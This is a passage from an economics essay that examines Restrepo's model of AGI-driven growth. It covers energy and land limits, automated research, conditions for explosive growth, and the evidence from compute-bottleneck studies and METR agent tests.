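Korinek and Suh chose the 10 percent share as an illustration, and it is more than twice what natural resources receive today. Their simulation leaves out technological progress other than automation. They study innovation in a separate extension without a fixed input, and leave a model that combines the two to future work. Their result therefore shows how a fixed input affects an economy without other technological progress, and it would be a mistake to treat the 25 years as a forecast.

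### Can AGI expand energy and land?

Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and land. This is clearly right for energy. Machines can build solar panels, reactors and power lines, so the economy can produce more energy, at least until the available sunlight and fuel limit it.

AI has used little of the world's energy so far. Somala and colleagues estimate that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. World electricity generation averages around 3,500 gigawatts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

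Replacing human labour could take far more power. The table shows how much power the economy would need for labour's share of income to fall to 50 percent and to 1 percent, if machines could do every task and power use per chip stayed at its level at the end of 2025. A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts.

| Operations per second to match one person | Power at a 50% labour share | Power at a 1% labour share |
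|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.075 terawatts | 7.5 terawatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 7.5 terawatts | 750 terawatts |
| 10¹⁶ | 75 terawatts | 7,500 terawatts |
| 10¹⁸ | 7,500 terawatts | 750,000 terawatts |

For comparison, people use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. At the top of Restrepo's range for the human brain, bringing labour's share down to 1 percent would take more than four times that much power as sunlight provides. Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ implies a much lower energy requirement, but even a 50 percent labour share would then require about twice the world's present electricity generation. At 38 billion dollars per gigawatt, the data centres for this would cost about 285 trillion dollars, or nearly two and a half years of world output.

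Better chips would lower all of these numbers, and there is good reason to expect them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so all the brains in the world together use about 160 gigawatts, roughly five times as much as AI data centres did in 2025. This shows that human-level work doesn't need terawatts. Energy therefore seems more likely to delay the replacement of human labour than to prevent it permanently.

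Energy is a more serious barrier to sustaining growth indefinitely. If energy use rose by 40 percent a year from today's 20 terawatts, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 27 years. Continued growth on Earth would then require more output from the same energy. Faster growth brings this limit closer, so Restrepo's reply holds for less time in the scenarios with the fastest growth.

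The reply is weaker for land. Machines can build upwards, farm more intensively or cover deserts with solar panels, but they can't enlarge the Earth's surface. The limits in the earlier table apply if land combines with other inputs at σ = 1. If σ is below 1, land eventually caps output, however cheap compute becomes.

As a limit on growth, minerals probably fall somewhere between energy and land. Copper has no fixed annual supply, but miners have to process more rock as the best ores run out. In the input-output calculations, poorer metal ores slow growth by only about two percentage points a year over the first several doublings of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil is a tighter limit, because building four times today's capital stock by present methods would use up most of what is left. The economy would have to switch to other sources of energy,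 which at current costs would slow growth.

Restrepo's own ceiling of 10⁵⁴ operations per second is further away. From its level at the end of 2025, compute would reach that ceiling in about 216 years if it grew by 40 percent a year, and in 66 years if it tripled every year. Energy and land could limit growth much earlier, perhaps before there is enough compute to automate the most demanding tasks.

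## When compute also does the research

So far, compute has only produced goods and services. Restrepo also considers an economy in which compute does research, and he finds that output then grows faster than compute. He adds a level of technology, Z, that makes all production more efficient:

Y = Z × F(production tasks)

growth rate of Z = research work / Z^β

Research work consists of tasks that follow the same rules as production tasks. Restrepo treats scientists as a separate group from production workers and assumes that every research task is a bottleneck.

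The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, doubling Z makes the same research work only an eighth as effective, so technology needs eight times as much research to keep growing at the same rate. With a fixed number of scientists, growth therefore slows. If technology is growing by 1 percent a year now, it will be growing by half a percent a year in about 33 years.

### Growth with automated research

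Machines eventually work on every research task, for the same reason that they work on every production task. If the economy uses a fraction λ of its compute Q for research, research work then becomes proportional to λQ plus the compute-equivalent of the scientists. Because the scientists' contribution is fixed, research work grows at the same rate as compute, g_Q, in the long run.

Technology can grow at a constant rate only if Z^β grows as fast as research work. If Z^β grows faster, ideas get harder to find more quickly than research expands, and progress slows down. If it grows more slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate of Z^β is β times the growth rate of Z, so technology settles at:

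g_Z = g_Q/β

Output is technology multiplied by the compute used in production, plus a human contribution that becomes negligible. Its growth rate is the sum of the two:

g_Y = g_Q × (1 + 1/β)

These are Restrepo's Propositions 9 and 10. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and β is 3, technology grows by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Growth rates in this section are continuously compounded, so they add up exactly. At the same β, an eightfold increase in compute doubles technology and raises output sixteenfold.

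Automated research also changes the earlier result that wages stop growing. A production worker now earns Z × A × compute-equivalent, so wages rise as fast as technology. In this example they grow by 10 percent a year, doubling every seven years. Workers' share of income still falls towards zero, because total income grows by 40 percent a year.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that β is 3.1 for the whole US economy. With that value, output in the example would grow by 39.7 percent a year.

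In some fields, β is far from the average. Bloom and colleagues find that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled roughly 20 times over the period they studied, which implies a β of only about 0.2. If every field were like chip-making, output in the example would grow by 180 percent a year.

Both estimates come from human research, and AI might do better or worse. Aghion and colleagues note that human researchers have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier, which may be less of a problem for AI. But if the easiest discoveries in a field have already been made, AI will also be left with the harder ones.

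### How much compute research should get

The fraction of compute used for research affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, as long as both research and production get some. If production got all the compute, output in the example would grow by 30 percent a year. If research got all of it, people would do all the production and output would grow by only 10 percent.

Proposition 11 gives the long-run fraction that maximises welfare:

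λ* = g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β)γg_Q)

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor people. If γ is 2, the same 1 percent rise is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

Suppose again that compute grows by 30 percent a year and β is 3, and let ρ be 2 percent. With γ = 2, research should get 0.3/(0.06 + 2.4), or about 12 percent of compute. With γ = 1, it should get about 24 percent. Research gets a smaller share when γ is high because its benefits mostly go to a future society that is already much richer.

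The best fraction is always below 1/(1 + β), which is 25 percent in this example. A fraction of 25 percent gives the highest possible long-run path of output. At that point, raising research compute by 1 percent eventually raises technology by a third of a percent, but immediately reduces the compute left for production by a third of a percent. The best fraction is lower because the loss comes before the gain.

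Research should get more than this at first if technology lags behind what the available compute could support. In that case, even Restrepo's model allows a short burst of extremely fast progress. Suppose scientists have been improving technology by 1 percent a year, and machines then take over and do 100 times as much research. Technology's growth rate jumps to 100 percent a year, falls to 21 percent by the time technology has doubled, less than two years later, and then approaches 10 percent.

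### The claim that growth does not explode

Restrepo concludes that automated research need not lead to an "intelligence or growth explosion", because an explosion would require an exploding amount of compute. In the introduction, he makes the stronger claim that automated research does not lead to a singularity.

The conclusion follows from his assumptions. Compute grows at a constant rate whatever happens to technology, and technology depends on compute, so technology can't keep accelerating by itself. But technology in this model makes everything more efficient except the production of compute. That exception is hard to justify, since chip factories, power plants and data centres should benefit from better technology too.

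Suppose instead that people buy compute out of output, as in the previous section, with a constant spending share s and a constant price p. Ignore wear and human labour, and keep the research fraction λ constant. The two growth rates become:

g_Q = sA(1 − λ)Z/p

g_Z = B̄λQ/Z^β

Here B̄ is the amount of research work that a unit of compute does. Better technology raises output per unit of compute, so people can buy compute faster. The extra compute does more research, which improves technology.

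The first equation implies that g_Q grows at the rate g_Z, and the second implies that g_Z grows at the rate g_Q − βg_Z. The ratio of technology growth to compute growth, g_Z/g_Q, is constant when these two rates are equal, which gives g_Z = g_Q/(1 + β). The ratio falls if technology grows faster than this and rises if it grows more slowly, so the economy approaches the constant ratio from any starting point.

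On this path, g_Q increases by g_Q²/(1 + β) per year. The solution is:

g_Q at time t = g_Q at the start / (1 − t × g_Q at the start/(1 + β))

The denominator reaches zero, and growth becomes infinite, after (1 + β)/g_Q years. With β = 3 and an initial g_Q of 30 percent, this takes 13.3 years:

| Year | Growth of compute | Growth of technology | Growth of output | Compute relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
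| 0 | 30% | 7.5% | 37.5% | 1 |
| 5 | 48% | 12% | 60% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 120% | 30% | 150% | 256 |
| 12 | 300% | 75% | 375% | 10,000 |
| 13 | 1,200% | 300% | 1,500% | 2.6 million |

In the early years, growth looks similar to ordinary exponential growth. After five years, compute has grown 6.6-fold, compared with 4.5-fold if it had kept growing by 30 percent a year. After 13 years, it has grown 2.6 million-fold, compared with 49-fold.

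A higher β delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. If β were 10, the explosion would take 37 years. Slower initial growth also delays it. With β = 3 and compute growing by 10 percent a year at first, it would take 40 years. Wear also slows the process, but growth still becomes infinite if compute is growing at the start, because technology keeps raising the growth rate.

### Explosions before full automation

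Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in the example above.

Korinek and Suh show in their own Proposition 11 that a Type II explosion doesn't require full automation if σ is 1. They assume a constant saving rate, no wear and a constant division of capital between production and research. In Restrepo's notation, growth explodes once:

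automated share of research / ((1 − automated share of production) × β) > 1

To see why, suppose machines do 80 percent of production tasks. A 1 percent rise in capital then raises output by only 0.8 percent, so technology has to improve by 0.2 percent for capital to keep growing at the same rate. If machines do 90 percent of research and β is 3, the extra capital eventually improves technology by 0.9/3, or 0.3 percent. This is more than the 0.2 percent needed, so growth accelerates.

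| Share of production automated | Share of research that must be automated if β = 1 | Share of research that must be automated if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |
| 50% | More than 50% | Even 100% is not enough |
| 80% | More than 20% | More than 60% |
| 90% | More than 10% | More than 30% |
| 99% | More than 1% | More than 3% |

Automating production matters more than automating research in this model. Once machines do all the production, any automation of research is enough, but fully automating research is enough by itself only if β is below 1. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their survey that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth, while automating research alone might not.

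Wages also become infinite in Korinek and Suh's explosion, because a worker always earns at least as much as a unit of capital and better technology keeps raising what capital earns.

Aghion and colleagues had already stated the condition for an explosion under partial automation, but their published proof contained an error. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) later gave a simpler proof, which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced in December 2025.

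With σ below 1, partial automation doesn't produce explosive growth unless the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero fast enough. Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to delay explosive growth by about 75 years, according to a summary of their webinar at Markus' Academy.

### What would stop the explosion

Output can't really become infinite, so the equations must leave out something that limits it. Korinek and Suh expect fixed inputs to eventually constrain both production and research. With σ = 1, however, land doesn't prevent the explosion if its share of income is below 1/β and research doesn't require land. When β is 3, that threshold is a third, so a land share of 10 percent would be too small to prevent the explosion.

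Technology may also have a maximum. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room for improvement. If Z stops rising, the growth of compute settles at a constant rate, which could still be very high.

Delays between research and its results would also prevent infinite output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that additional research may take a few years to improve technology. If the delay is always at least one year, this year's technology depends only on research from earlier years, when compute was finite, so technology and output must be finite too. Growth can still accelerate forever, which makes this a Type I explosion.

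These limits make an infinite growth rate impossible, but they don't rule out several years of rapidly rising growth. Restrepo's result therefore gives little reason to dismiss an explosion in that looser sense.

### Better software on the same hardware

The explosion described so far depends on people building more and more hardware. A faster version would need no new chips, because better algorithms would let the same hardware run more AI researchers, who would then improve the algorithms further.

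If hardware is fixed, the amount of research is proportional to the quality of the software, S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S/S^β, or S^(1−β). That rate rises over time only if β for software is below 1, a much stricter condition than when output buys compute. The economy-wide estimate of 3.1 would be far too high to meet it.

But software seems to improve more easily than the economy as a whole. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects published estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This number corresponds to 1/β, so it must be above 1 for an explosion. The central estimates include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most are above 1, but their ranges generally extend below it.

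The software and hardware loops can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive and higher output funds more research, so no single field has to meet the condition for an explosion by itself. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, growth becomes infinite within six years if machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The six-year figure depends on recent trends continuing, so it is much less certain than the general point that the loops can reinforce each other.

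Adding researchers who work in parallel could also speed up progress less than these models assume. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could postpone the explosion. Restrepo's model leaves out this effect, since doubling research work always doubles the speed of progress at a given level of technology.

### Thinking or experiments?

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and large experiments take a lot of compute. If more thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a software explosion will fizzle out while hardware is fixed.

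*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses spending as a rough guide to the importance of thinking. About 70 percent of research and development spending goes to labour, so ten times as much thinking would produce about five times as much research work if σ were 1. Jones and Tonetti's formula for weak links implies that even unlimited thinking would multiply research work by at most 3.3 if σ were 0.5, and by at most 1.7 if σ were 0.3.

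In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure σ for AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute.

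In the first version of their model, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that more thinking can easily replace compute. In the second version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so the cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages even though compute has become cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

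We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu don't observe how much compute the companies used for research, so they assume it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in every year, but testing the second version requires measuring that number. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second calculation, so its very close fit to the data is not strong evidence.

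The value of σ matters less for Restrepo's result than for a software explosion. If an experiment takes a fixed amount of compute, more compute allows more experiments and more thinking, so research work grows in proportion to compute even if σ is zero. But if experiments always have to be nearly as large as the best current models, and those models grow as fast as total compute, the number of experiments stays the same however much compute the economy has. With σ below 1, progress then eventually slows. This would violate Restrepo's assumption that compute requirements settle at finite values. It is a more serious problem for AI research than for fields like medicine or materials science, where experiments don't have to grow with the world's computing power.

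### Evidence from AI agents

Tadepalli's paper uses tests of AI agents to estimate whether a software explosion is likely. In the model, hardware and the number of human researchers are fixed, and research tasks are complements. Growth explodes only if two things improve quickly enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it does per unit of compute. If only the share rises, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and if only the work per unit of compute rises, the tasks humans still have to do hold back research.

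No public list shows which AI research tasks machines can do, so Tadepalli relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software and research tasks and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Since 2023, the length of task that the best agents complete in half of their attempts has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, and attributes 46 percent of the trend to better software rather than more compute.

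On these figures, automation is advancing about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency, the work that AI does per unit of compute, is much closer to the threshold. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Doubling research effort therefore raises efficiency about 2.1-fold, barely more than the twofold increase an explosion requires.

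Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and growth exploded in 49 percent of them, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations. The automation estimate also depends on the lengths of only 96 test tasks, which may not represent the longest and hardest parts of research.

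The model leaves out compute for experiments, and including it could easily change the result. Companies have greatly increased their computing power along with their staff, so thinking alone probably didn't produce all the past gains in efficiency. Suppose compute for experiments grew only as fast as staff, and thinking has a weight of 70 percent in research. With hardware fixed, doubling the amount of thinking would raise efficiency only about 1.7-fold, which is too little for a software explosion. If compute for experiments grew faster than staff, the gain would be even smaller.
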